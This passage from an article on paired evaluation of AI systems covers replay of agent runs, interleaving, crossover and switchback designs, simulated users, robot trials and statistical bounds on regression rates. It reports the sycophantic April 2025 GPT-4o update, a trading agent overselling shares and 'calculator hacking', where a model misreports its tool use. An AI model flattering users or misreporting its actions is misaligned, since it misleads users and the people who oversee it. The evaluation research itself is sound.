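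In one of the six test cases, a trading agent received a request for a trade worth about $1,000 but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The replay feeds the model's recorded mistake to a new version of the trading tool, so the developer can see whether the tool now blocks the sale. In all six cases, the test failed on the faulty tool and passed on the corrected one. The cases are short and use simulated models, but they show how a recording of a past accident can serve as a permanent test.

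Replaying a recorded run works well when only the code around the model has changed. A new model has to run live, and its requests may not match the recording. *Chronicle* answers the third call to a tool with the third recorded reply. If the candidate checks the stock before a refund and the baseline never did, there is no recorded reply to that check, and the replay stops with an error.

A change in the sequence of calls can do more damage because it may go unnoticed. Suppose the baseline looked up order 17 and then order 18, but the candidate looks up order 18 first. The candidate makes the same number of calls but receives the details of order 17 when it asks for order 18. Chawla and Koul acknowledge this problem. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) avoids it by checking both the content of each request and its position in the run before returning a recorded reply.

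Checking only a request's content would not be enough, because the correct response can depend on earlier actions. If the baseline read a customer's balance and then issued a refund, the recording contains the balance before the refund. A candidate that issues the refund first and then sends the same balance request should get a different number.

A strict recording can fail to match a new run even when nothing has changed. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 synthetic data problems. The model reached the same final decision all three times on 84% of the problems, but it called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. For the other 74%, a recording of any one run would have failed to match at least one of the other two.

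The evaluator therefore needs a rule for unmatched requests, and Khatchadourian recommends stating it explicitly. The obvious choices all have drawbacks:

- Dropping the episode removes cases where the candidate behaves differently, which is where regressions are most likely.
- Returning an error penalises the candidate for a question that the real service could have answered.
- Calling the real service brings back the noise that the recording removed, and may have real consequences.

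A simulator that can answer any reasonable request avoids these problems, but someone has to build it and check that it behaves like the real service. That work is usually worthwhile for a test that will compare many future candidates.

### A fixed world with free sampling

Evaluators often control the environment but not the model's sampling. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) used this partial coupling to compare two policies for an agent whose notes about a simulated world become outdated as paths close and prices change. The ERRAND method decides when checking a note is worth an action, while a simpler policy checks the most doubtful note whenever its budget allows.

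For each seed, both policies ran on the same machine with the same starting notes, tasks and schedule of changes in the world. Fixed rules decided whether the agent had succeeded. The Qwen3 model controlling the agent sampled freely, and Wu and colleagues say a rerun would reproduce the world but not the exact results.

Over five seeds, ERRAND succeeded on 71.9% of the relevant steps and the simpler policy on 61.9%, with a 95% interval for the difference of 8.6 to 11.4 points. The standard deviations across seeds were 2.3 and 2.0 points, so the difference between independent runs would have had a variance of about 2.3² + 2.0² = 9.3. The paired interval implies a variance of only about 1.3. Without partial coupling, matching this precision would therefore have taken roughly seven times as many runs, though five seeds give only a rough estimate. Partial coupling probably worked so well because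 much of the sampling noise averaged out over each run's 2,000 steps.

The evidence about single tasks is weaker. In one pair of runs, the type of fuse needed for a delivery changed at step 641. Under the simpler policy, the agent had last checked the type at step 503, and its delivery failed at step 720. Under ERRAND, the agent happened to learn the new type at step 690 and delivered successfully at step 722.

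The logs show why the first delivery failed, but with free sampling, the agent in a rerun might pass the right place at a different time and either learn about the change or miss it. Wu and colleagues also chose this pair because one policy failed and the other succeeded. They base their claims on differences between seeds, never on single runs, which is the right standard for a partly coupled experiment.

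### Who can fix which noise

The table below distinguishes three roles. The outside tester uses a finished agent over the internet. The model's developer runs the model and its sampler. The simulator's owner runs the environment but calls someone else's model. One team can have more than one role. Anyone who downloads and runs an open model has the same control over its noise as the developer.

Access through a provider is the main limit for the other two roles. Some leading models don't accept a temperature setting, according to Shah, and a seed doesn't guarantee that a remote service will repeat its output. Providers also change their models over time, so *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, doesn't claim to reproduce remote model calls exactly.

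| Source of noise | Outside tester | Model's developer | Simulator's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Only if the provider keeps it unchanged | Yes | Only if the provider keeps it unchanged |
| Rounding and batch size | No | Yes, on the same hardware and software | No |
| Token sampling | At best partly, through a seed | Yes | At best partly, through a seed |
| Files and databases at the start | Partly, through a test account | Only in its own test environment | Yes |
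| Clock and random tool faults | No | Only in its own test environment | Yes |
| Third-party services | No | With recordings or a simulated replacement | With recordings or a simulated replacement |
| Simulated users and model-based graders | Yes, with an open model it runs itself | Yes | Yes, with an open model it runs itself |

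## Comparisons with live users and physical robots

An evaluator can reset a simulator but not a person. Reading the baseline's answer first changes how someone responds to the candidate's answer. Physical scenes never recur exactly either. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robot learning, cites a robot policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and later, after an unrelated change to the lab, in 0 of 8 from the same starting conditions. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided split about once in 500 times.

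Evaluators therefore use designs in which the two versions share some conditions but not others.

| Design | Shared by both versions | Not shared | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side answers | User, message and conversation so far | Everything after the user's choice | Which answer users prefer when they see both |
| Interleaved search results | User and query | The full list each version would have shown | Whose results users pick from a merged list |
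| Crossover experiment | User | Week, tasks and earlier experience | Average effect on users |
| Switchback experiment | City or market | Time of day and demand | Average effect on the whole system |
| Shadow run or log replay | Message and conversation so far | The user's reaction to the new reply | How often the next reply has a given fault |
| Simulated users | Everything the evaluator can reset | Nothing, if the evaluator resets it all | Any of the claims, but only for simulated users |
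| Matched robot trials | Layout, approximately | Lighting, wear and exact positions | Average success on those layouts |

### Two answers on one screen

Chat services sometimes show a user two answers to the same message and ask which is better. This removes the differences between users and between questions that add noise to an ordinary A/B test. But the comparison covers only one reply. The user then responds to what they have just read, and usually only one of the two conversations continues, so the test can't show which answer would have led to a better conversation.

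Seeing both answers can also change the user's judgement. For example, when a user asks for an opinion on a business plan, one version might praise it while the other points out that the costs exceed the income. A user who saw only the praise might be happy with it, but next to the criticism it might look empty, or the criticism might look rude. The user's choice fairly measures preference between the two answers, but in normal use people see only one.

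### Merging two search rankings

Interleaving merges two rankings into one list and counts whose results users pick. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, describe how Airbnb does this:

1. Toss a coin to decide which ranker goes first.
2. Take each ranker's highest listing that is not yet in the merged list.
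3. If the two listings differ, add both and record which ranker each came from. If they are the same, add the listing once and credit neither ranker.
4. Repeat until the list is full. When a user books a listing, credit the ranker it came from.

Suppose the baseline ranks listings as A, B, C, D, E and the candidate ranks them as B, C, A, F, G. If the baseline goes first, the merged list is A, B, C, D, F. A booking of A or D counts for the baseline, a booking of B or F counts for the candidate, and a booking of C counts for neither.

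Bookings on Airbnb are rare, and an A/B test has to detect a difference between two groups of people with different budgets and plans. Interleaving compares the rankers within each user's own choices, so it needed only about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test. One check used a deliberately bad ranker that moved a random listing to the top. Interleaving detected the harm with one day's data from a fraction of the traffic, while the A/B test took weeks. *Debiased balanced interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a 60-fold gain in sensitivity across ten experiments. An earlier study, *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (Chapelle et al., 2012), used data from two commercial search engines and a search system for scientific papers.

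A sensitive test can still favor the wrong ranker. Airbnb compared 29 interleaving results with A/B tests of the same rankers, and the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time. Some of the disagreements may come from noise in the A/B tests, but Zhang and colleagues found a systematic cause as well. One candidate ranker moved some listings up to serve a goal besides bookings. In the A/B test, users who saw only the candidate's list booked about as often as users who saw the baseline's. In the interleaving test, which merged the two lists, users saw the baseline's more attractive listings next to the candidate's and chose them, so the candidate lost clearly.

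The A/B test better predicts what would happen after release, when users would see only the candidate's list. Airbnb therefore uses interleaving to choose which candidates go on to an A/B test. Chatbot developers can't use interleaving directly, because merging two answers sentence by sentence would rarely produce a sensible answer.

### The same user in different weeks

In a crossover experiment, each user gets both versions at different times. Half the users have the baseline in week 1 and the candidate in week 2, and the other half have them in the opposite order. The evaluator subtracts each user's week 1 score from their week 2 score. If D₁ is the average change for users who moved from baseline to candidate, and D₂ is the average change for those who moved the other way, the estimated effect of the candidate is

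(D₁ − D₂)/2.

Suppose the candidate raises satisfaction by 4 points, and everyone is 1 point happier in week 2 because of a holiday. Then D₁ is +5, D₂ is −3, and the estimate is 4. The holiday's effect cancels out, as do lasting differences between users.

The main problem is carryover, where one version still affects users after they have switched to the other. If 2 of the candidate's 4 points last into the following week, users who had the candidate first drop by only 1 point. D₂ is then −1, and the estimate falls to 3. With chatbots, carryover can happen because the system saves memories about the user, old conversations stay open, or people keep habits they learned from the first version.

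An evaluator can reduce carryover with a washout period, which means leaving out the data from a period just after the switch. This works for effects that fade, but users won't forget a useful trick in a week. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) describes a way to measure the carryover instead. It adds a group that keeps the baseline for both weeks and a group that keeps the candidate. In week 2, the users who have just left the candidate and those who never had it are all using the baseline, so any difference between their average scores is carryover. This design is less precise because half the users no longer switch.

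A crossover experiment tests both systems on the same user but not on the same prompts, because people ask for different things each week. If a user fares worse with the candidate, their requests may have been harder that week. Switching a user between the systems many times could reveal the average effect on that person, but few products could do this without annoying them.

In some systems, users also affect one another. Suppose an AI system assigns couriers to food orders, and a candidate version handles half the orders in a city. If it takes the nearest couriers, the baseline is left with distant ones, and an A/B test will exaggerate the candidate's advantage. A switchback experiment avoids this by running one version across the whole city for several hours at a time, choosing the version at random for each block. The simplest estimate is the average result in the candidate's blocks minus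 the average in the baseline's.

*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) points out that the precision of a switchback experiment depends on the number of assignments. Two weeks of four-hour blocks provide only 84 assignments, however many orders the city has. Shorter blocks would provide more, but carryover would affect a larger part of each block, because the couriers start where the previous version sent them.

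Evaluators can ignore the first part of each block, called a burn-in period. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculated how much this helps in systems where the influence of the past decays exponentially. Halving the error requires an experiment four times as long if there is no carryover, but eight times as long with carryover and a standard design. Well-chosen burn-in periods reduce this to little more than four times as long.

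### Replaying old conversations

In a shadow run, the candidate receives a copy of each live request, but the user sees only the baseline's reply. A log replay does the same thing later with stored conversations. Both designs protect users from an untested model. The two versions answer the same message after the same history, but no user reacts to the candidate's reply.

Airbnb fills this gap by assuming that users are less likely to book a listing further down the page. It runs both rankers on every search, shows the user one list, and checks where the hidden list placed the listing that the user booked. Suppose the booked listing was third in the visible list and tenth in the hidden one. The method ignores the first two places of the difference, which leaves five, and with one of the settings Airbnb tested, it credits the visible ranker with a gain of 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 bookings. This figure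 is a guess about how much less likely the user was to book the listing in tenth place, since the user never saw the hidden list. On Airbnb's main measure, the method needs about a fifteenth of the traffic of an A/B test.

OpenAI tested log replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers picked random user messages, deleted everything that came afterwards and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate of misbehaviour after release.

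OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical replay forecast of a misbehaviour's rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only some of these misbehaviours. On those, the replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests.

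The replay did less well for GPT-5.4, the only release for which the team fixed its forecasts before seeing the outcomes. Overall, it was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

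Williams and colleagues used an A/A comparison to find the cause of the errors. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with its real behaviour. The model and the conversations were the same, so any systematic difference had to come from the replay software and its imitation of ChatGPT's tools. This difference explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Giving the new model conversations that an older model had begun contributed less to the errors.

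A developer looking for regressions should therefore replay both versions, and not compare the candidate's replayed replies with the baseline's original ones. Distortions in the replay then affect both versions and partly cancel. (If the replay prevents a fault from appearing at all, though, neither version will show it.)

Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. OpenAI used a language model to imitate the tools in 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. A second model was then given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, once the first model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

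Replay also misses rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Outside researchers, who have no access to private logs, can replay public conversations instead. Estimates from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

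In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the company released the update, offline tests generally looked good and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user.

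Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone called it too sycophantic. The same article says the update won its A/B tests because users came back more often.

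A paired design with the same measures of success would not have caught the problem. Pairing reduces noise, but noise did not mislead OpenAI. If users really preferred the flattering replies, comparing their ratings more precisely would only have made the update look like a safer choice. OpenAI's usual A/B tests already include side-by-side preferences, which are a paired measure.

A log replay that measured sycophancy would probably have caught it. OpenAI could have taken past messages in which users shared a plan or a belief, generated replies from both versions and graded each reply for flattery. Suppose only the new version's reply was flattering on 10% of messages, and only the old version's was on 5%. By the earlier paired-test formula, about 370 messages would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Testers could also have read pairs of old and new replies and described what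 had changed, which might have turned a vague sense that the model was off into something they could count.

Later results support this, though indirectly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy test on a fixed set of messages. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, so the offline test gave a reasonable idea of the change users would see. But the test did not include the April version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score.

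Replaying single replies would still miss harm that builds up slowly. In its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). To study these changes, an evaluator must either follow real users for weeks or find a substitute for them in long conversations.

### Language models that play the user

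Simulated users run by a language model with a fixed seed, like the customers described earlier, allow couplings that are impossible with people. The results are useful only if the simulated users behave enough like real ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

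Most simulators were easier to deal with than people. They gave all the details at once and rarely complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. In a small trial, a prompt based on these findings made one simulator more lifelike in some ways but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

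The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer who upgrades the simulator between testing the baseline and the candidate could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

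Seshadri and colleagues also had people from four countries attempt 18 of the tasks. Among American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. A candidate could get worse for the second group without the simulation revealing it.

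Part of the mismatch with people is regression to the mean, because the researchers sorted tasks by the number of successes in five simulated runs and then used those same runs as the simulator's score. On tasks with no simulated successes, American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time. If the true success rates of tasks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a task that failed all five simulated runs would still have a 1/7 (14%) chance of succeeding on the next one. The gap between the two dialects doesn't have this problem, because it compares people with people.

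A developer comparing two versions needs simulated and real users to favour the same one, so a simulator that makes both versions look 10 points better does no harm. Neither study shows whether the two kinds of user agree, because both studies were designed to compare users rather than agents. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites more encouraging results from SimulatorArena, in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did, but only for maths tutoring and document writing.

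Simulated customers probably cause errors in customer service evaluations. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes one who supplies a phone number before the agent has asked for it. A candidate that has stopped asking for missing details would do as well as the baseline with this customer, but would fail with real people who wait for the question.

Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full comparison with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent in commercial use that is also tested in simulation first. Each new version goes through a fixed simulated test and an inspection of the resulting conversations before it is compared with the current version online.

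### Robots in the same starting position

Robot researchers can't reset a room exactly, so they try to make the remaining differences affect both versions equally. The Toyota Research Institute did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which reports 1,800 real-world trials of tasks such as coring an apple and setting a breakfast tray. The operator ran every policy on one starting layout, in random order, before moving to the next, and didn't know which policy was running. To restore a layout, the operator moved the objects until the live camera picture matched a stored image.

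Random order matters because conditions drift. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) lists lighting, wear and the operator's attention as examples. If one policy ran all morning and the other all afternoon, a change in sunlight could look like a difference between policies. Human scoring also introduces error. When other staff at the institute rechecked about a quarter of nearly 2,700 trials, they disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them.

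Each policy had 50 trials per task and condition, enough to detect only large differences. With success rates near 50% and independent trials, the standard error of the difference between two policies is 10 percentage points. Matching the layouts should reduce the standard error somewhat. Even so, in two of three familiar real-world tasks under normal conditions, the institute found that policies trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one did significantly better than policies trained on that task alone.

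*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) also matched the random noise across policies. Operators who saw only anonymous labels ran each of five policies three times on each of 28 layouts restored from photographs, for 420 trials in total. The researchers counted each layout as one result and used the coin-toss test described earlier to compare policies. If two policies score differently on 15 layouts, one must win at least 12 of those for the result to be significant.

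The weak point of this study is that two of the policies ran later than the other three on 25 of the 28 layouts. Matching a photograph doesn't rule out the kind of change in the lab that cut successes from 13 in 20 trials to none in 8. *Mulligan* guards against such changes by alternating between policies within a single session, with the same 50 starting states for every policy.

*RoboArena* (2025) lets evaluators at different institutions choose their own tasks and surroundings instead of standardising scenes across laboratories. Each evaluator compares two policies in the chosen setting without knowing which is which, then adds the result to a shared ranking. The ranking covers a wider range of conditions than any one lab could provide, but it provides little information about a particular task.

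Even a carefully matched pair of trials is weak evidence about a single episode. A millimetre's difference in an object's position can decide whether a gripper holds it, and an operator can't place objects that precisely, even with a photograph as a guide. It takes many repeats to show that a policy has become less reliable on one layout, as it does for a single prompt. Even if the old policy succeeds in all three of its trials and the new one fails in all three, the one-sided p-value is 0.05 before correcting for testing 28 layouts.

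## Which per-episode claims the data cannot settle

A live user or a physical robot goes through each episode once, with one version of the system. More trials improve the estimate of each version's success rate, but no trial shows both versions' outcomes on the same episode. An ordinary A/B test therefore measures the marginal distribution of each version's outcomes but not their joint distribution. The two success rates still limit how many episodes can have gone worse with the new version.

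### From two success rates to a range

Let p₀ be the baseline's success rate, p₁ the candidate's, and r the regression rate, the share of episodes in which the candidate fails and the baseline would have succeeded. Four facts limit r:

- The baseline succeeds in every regression, so r is at most p₀.
- The candidate fails in every regression, so r is at most 1 − p₁.
- Improvements minus regressions equal p₁ − p₀, and the share of improvements can't be negative, so r is at least p₀ − p₁.
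- r itself can't be negative.

Together they give

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ r ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The two success rates alone can't narrow the range, because the best and worst joinings in the example with rates of 0.6 and 0.7 reach its two ends.

| Baseline succeeds | Candidate succeeds | Lowest possible regression rate | Highest possible regression rate |
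|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 99% | 0% | 1% |

Unlike a confidence interval, this range doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

Even a narrow range for the regression rate can be useless for judging a particular failure. Suppose both versions succeed 90% of the time and the candidate has just failed. At most 10% of episodes are regressions, but the candidate fails in only 10% of episodes, so all of its failures could be regressions, or none. The chance that the baseline would have succeeded in this episode could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

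A large drop in the success rate leaves less doubt about how many episodes regressed. If the rate falls from 90% with the baseline to 50% with the candidate, regressions make up 40% to 50% of all episodes. The baseline would therefore have succeeded in at least four out of five of the episodes the candidate fails.

### What user characteristics add

Developers can narrow the range if they know something about their users. In this invented example, half the users are novices and half are experts:

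| | Baseline succeeds | Candidate succeeds | Possible regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 80% | 60% | 20–40% |
| Experts | 20% | 40% | 0–20% |
| All users, from the overall rates only | 50% | 50% | 0–50% |
| All users, averaging the two groups | 50% | 50% | 10–30% |

The overall success rate hasn't changed, but the update made outcomes worse for at least 10% of users. Kallus proves that averaging the groups' bounds in this way gives the tightest range the data allow. If μ₀(X) and μ₁(X) are the success rates before and after the update for users with characteristics X, the share of users made worse off lies between the average of max(0, μ₀(X) − μ₁(X)) and the average of min(μ₀(X), 1 − μ₁(X)).

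Only some divisions into groups narrow the range. The lower end rises only if the success rate falls in some groups and rises in others. The upper end falls only if the two success rates add up to more than 100% in some groups and less than 100% in others. The division into novices and experts meets both conditions.

A regression rate of 10% to 30% also means that at least half of the worst-affected fifth of users lost a success, and possibly all of them did. The developer could keep novices on the baseline and move only experts to the candidate. The regression rate among all users would then be between 0 and 10%.

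Kallus applied the method to an experiment in France that offered unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public provider or counselling from a private one, and measured whether they found work within six months. On average, public counselling did slightly better than private. From the averages alone, a switch from private to public could have harmed no one. After Kallus took the participants' characteristics into account, the lower bound on the share harmed was above zero, and so was the lower end of its confidence interval, which means that some people who found work with private counselling would have remained unemployed with public counselling.

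Kallus's lower bound on harm uses only groups whose average outcome would fall. It equals the average drop in outcome across those groups multiplied by their share of the population. It doesn't identify which individuals would be harmed, and it can't detect harm in a group where equally many people gain.

Searching the data for groups that lost can create false evidence of harm, because some groups will appear to lose by chance. Kallus's method therefore uses one part of the data to guess which people lose and another part to measure their average loss. A bad guess weakens the lower bound but does not invalidate it.

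Kallus also proves that the regression rate is identified exactly when, for almost every combination of characteristics, at least one version always produces the same outcome. For example, if the baseline always succeeds for a certain kind of user, every failure of the candidate in that group is a regression. When both versions' outcomes vary within a group, the data are consistent with a range of regression rates.

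### What rerunning each prompt adds

With AI systems, an evaluator can treat each prompt as its own group and run both versions on it many times. If both solve a prompt 90% of the time, the regression rate on that prompt is between 0 and 10%. Three invented benchmarks, on which both versions have an average success rate of 50%, show how much this can help.

| Success rates on individual prompts, same for both versions | Possible regression rate |
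|---|---|
| 50% on every prompt | 0–50% |
| 90% on half the prompts, 10% on the rest | 0–10% |
| 100% on half the prompts, 0% on the rest | 0% |

The gap disappears in the last row because the outcomes are deterministic. Only one version needs to be deterministic for this to happen. If the baseline never fails a critical prompt and the candidate fails it 3% of the time, exactly 3% of episodes on that prompt are regressions.

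More reruns make the success rates more precise, but they don't eliminate the uncertainty about per-episode regressions, because they don't show which baseline run to pair with which candidate run.

With few reruns, the calculated range is also too narrow. Suppose both versions solve every prompt half the time and the evaluator runs each version ten times per prompt. Putting the measured success rates into the formula gives an average range of about 9% to 41%, although the true range is 0 to 50%. On each prompt, one version usually scores higher by chance, and the formula counts every apparent loss as harm. Judging suspect prompts only on fresh runs, as in the earlier two-stage search, removes this false evidence of harm.

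### Losing one point or nine

With graded scores, an evaluator may want to know how many episodes lost at least a certain number of points. Andrey Kolmogorov asked what the distributions of two random quantities imply about the distribution of their sum. Makarov was the first to solve this problem, in 1981, according to Fan and Park's *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (2006). The same method works for the difference between two scores.

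Write Y₀ for the baseline's score and Y₁ for the candidate's. The Makarov bounds on the share of episodes in which the candidate scores lower are:

- **Lowest:** the largest value, over all thresholds t, of P(Y₁ ≤ t) − P(Y₀ ≤ t), or 0 if that is never positive.
- **Highest:** 1 minus the largest value, over all thresholds t, of P(Y₀ ≤ t) − P(Y₁ < t).

If the candidate scores 5 or less in 40% of episodes and the baseline does so in only 30%, then in at least 10% of episodes the candidate scores 5 or less and the baseline scores more. At least 10% of episodes are therefore regressions. For an upper bound, suppose instead that the baseline scores 5 or less in 70% of episodes and the candidate scores below 5 in 20%. Then in at least 50% of episodes the baseline scores at most 5 and the candidate at least 5, so at most 50% can be regressions.

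The range can be very wide. Suppose both versions give each whole score from 1 to 10 equally often:

| Loss compared with the baseline | Possible share of episodes |
|---|---|
| At least 1 point | 0–90% |
| At least 5 points | 0–50% |
| At least 9 points | 0–10% |

The 90% figure occurs if the candidate scores one point less than the baseline in every episode, except that it scores 10 whenever the baseline scores 1. Nine episodes in ten lose a point, one gains nine, and the average stays the same. The 50% figure in the next row occurs if the baseline's scores of 6 to 10 become 1 to 5 and its scores of 1 to 5 become 6 to 10.

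These are different couplings, and no single coupling reaches both limits. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) makes the same point about Makarov bounds in general. Each limit can be attained or approached, but one joint distribution can't attain them all. An evaluator should therefore not add up the worst cases from several rows.

Whole-number scores can also tie, and a formula that counts ties as regressions would overstate how many episodes could be worse under the candidate. In this example, up to 90% of episodes could be worse, but up to 100% could be no better, since every episode could be a tie.

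The bounds also apply only to the total change. They don't cover how many users lost specifically because the candidate's answers became longer, for example. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) studies such questions and notes that they need additional structure.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

Economists met the same problem when evaluating job training. *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* (Clements, Heckman and Smith, 1994) analysed the earnings and employment of adult women in an American training experiment. The experiment determined the average effect, but the data were compatible with a wide variety of individual effects. The published version, *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997), concluded that the classical bounds were not very informative.

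To get plausible results, they had to assume that women who would do well with training would also tend to do well without it. The strongest version is rank preservation, where the person with the highest outcome under one treatment also has the highest under the other, and so on down the list. When both versions of an AI system succeed half the time, the possible regression rate depends heavily on the assumption:

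| Assumption | Regression rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0–50% |
| Successes don't tend to occur in different episodes | 0–25% |
| The two outcomes are independent | 25% |
| Ranks are preserved | 0% |
| No one is harmed | 0% |

Rank preservation has some justification in job training, because skills and health affect a person's earnings with or without a course. Clements and colleagues also point out that certain economic models of how people decide whether to join a programme imply strong positive dependence. Neither reason applies to the random numbers that select a language model's tokens.

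An evaluator can check whether rank preservation holds across prompts. Cacioli's comparison of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 clearly contradicts it, because results improved on many questions and got worse on many others. But when each version draws its own random numbers, the evaluator cannot check whether rank preservation holds for the randomness that remains on a single prompt.

Analysts can also assume rank preservation without noticing. They do so, for example, when they take a rise in the median score from 6 to 7 to mean that a typical user gained a point. Fan and Park show that differences between percentiles describe individual changes only if ranks are preserved and the differences grow with rank. In the example with scores from 1 to 10, every percentile stayed the same while up to 90% of episodes lost a point.

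Djebbari and Smith (2008), in *Heterogeneous impacts in PROGRESA*, used more than one assumption to study a Mexican programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school. Besides the bounds, they tried rank preservation and a very different assumption, that a family's gain was unrelated to how well off it would have been without the programme. They found strong evidence that effects differed between observable groups, but only modest evidence of further differences within them. An evaluator of AI systems can likewise report how much the estimated regression rate changes with the assumption.

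Assuming that no one is harmed would settle the matter, but it assumes the answer. Data can sometimes refute this assumption. A fall in any group's success rate is enough, and Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, points out that comparing an experiment with data from outside it can also refute the assumption.

Suppose 50% of users succeed with each version in an A/B test. The developer then lets similar users choose their version, and 70% succeed. If the candidate harmed no one, every user would do at least as well with the candidate as with the version they chose, so no more than 50% could have succeeded. At least 20% of users must therefore have chosen the baseline, succeeded with it, and been people who would have failed with the candidate. (This requires that a version works equally well for a user whether they choose it or receive it at random.)

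### A better distribution that loses half the time

Without such assumptions, stochastic dominance does not rule out regressions. If the candidate dominates the baseline, Strassen's theorem guarantees that there is a coupling in which the candidate never scores lower, but the actual coupling may be different. Conversely, if such a coupling exists, the candidate dominates the baseline, because it must be at least as likely to exceed every threshold.

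For a single score, the proof draws one random percentile and assigns each version the score at that percentile of its own distribution. This preserves both distributions, and the dominating candidate scores at least as high as the other version at every percentile.

Lindvall (1999), in *On Strassen's Theorem on Stochastic Domination*, notes that Strassen mentioned the result only briefly in his 1965 paper, as a special case. Lindvall also proves that, among the couplings with no regressions, there is one in which the two versions tie as often as in any possible coupling.

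The real episodes may follow another coupling, however. Suppose the environment is equally likely to be in either of two states:

| State | Baseline's score | Candidate's score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 1 |

In this example, episodes are split equally between two states. The baseline scores 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, while the candidate scores 3 in the first and 1 in the second. The candidate's score distribution dominates the baseline's, because both exceed 1 half the time and only the candidate ever exceeds 2. The candidate's average is also higher, at 2 against 1.5. Yet it does worse than the baseline in the second state, which is half of all episodes.

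Strassen's coupling pairs the candidate's 1 with the baseline's 1 and its 3 with the baseline's 2. The two scores in each pair come from different states, so neither pair occurs in a real episode. If the evaluator can see the state, comparing the versions within each state gives the exact regression rate, which is 50%. Without the state, the Makarov bounds only place the rate between 0 and 50%.

When an answer has several scores, dominance on each score separately isn't enough even for the theorem to apply. Suppose half the baseline's answers are both correct and polite, and the other half are neither. Half the candidate's answers are correct but rude, and the other half are polite but wrong. Both versions are correct half the time and polite half the time. But no coupling can make the candidate at least as good on both scores in every episode, because the candidate never gives an answer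 that is both correct and polite. *Coupling Theory, Optimal Transport, and Strassen’s Theorem Beyond Regular Orders* (2025) states the general form of the theorem, which also requires comparing the probabilities of combinations of scores.

### A simulator gives an answer, but to which question?

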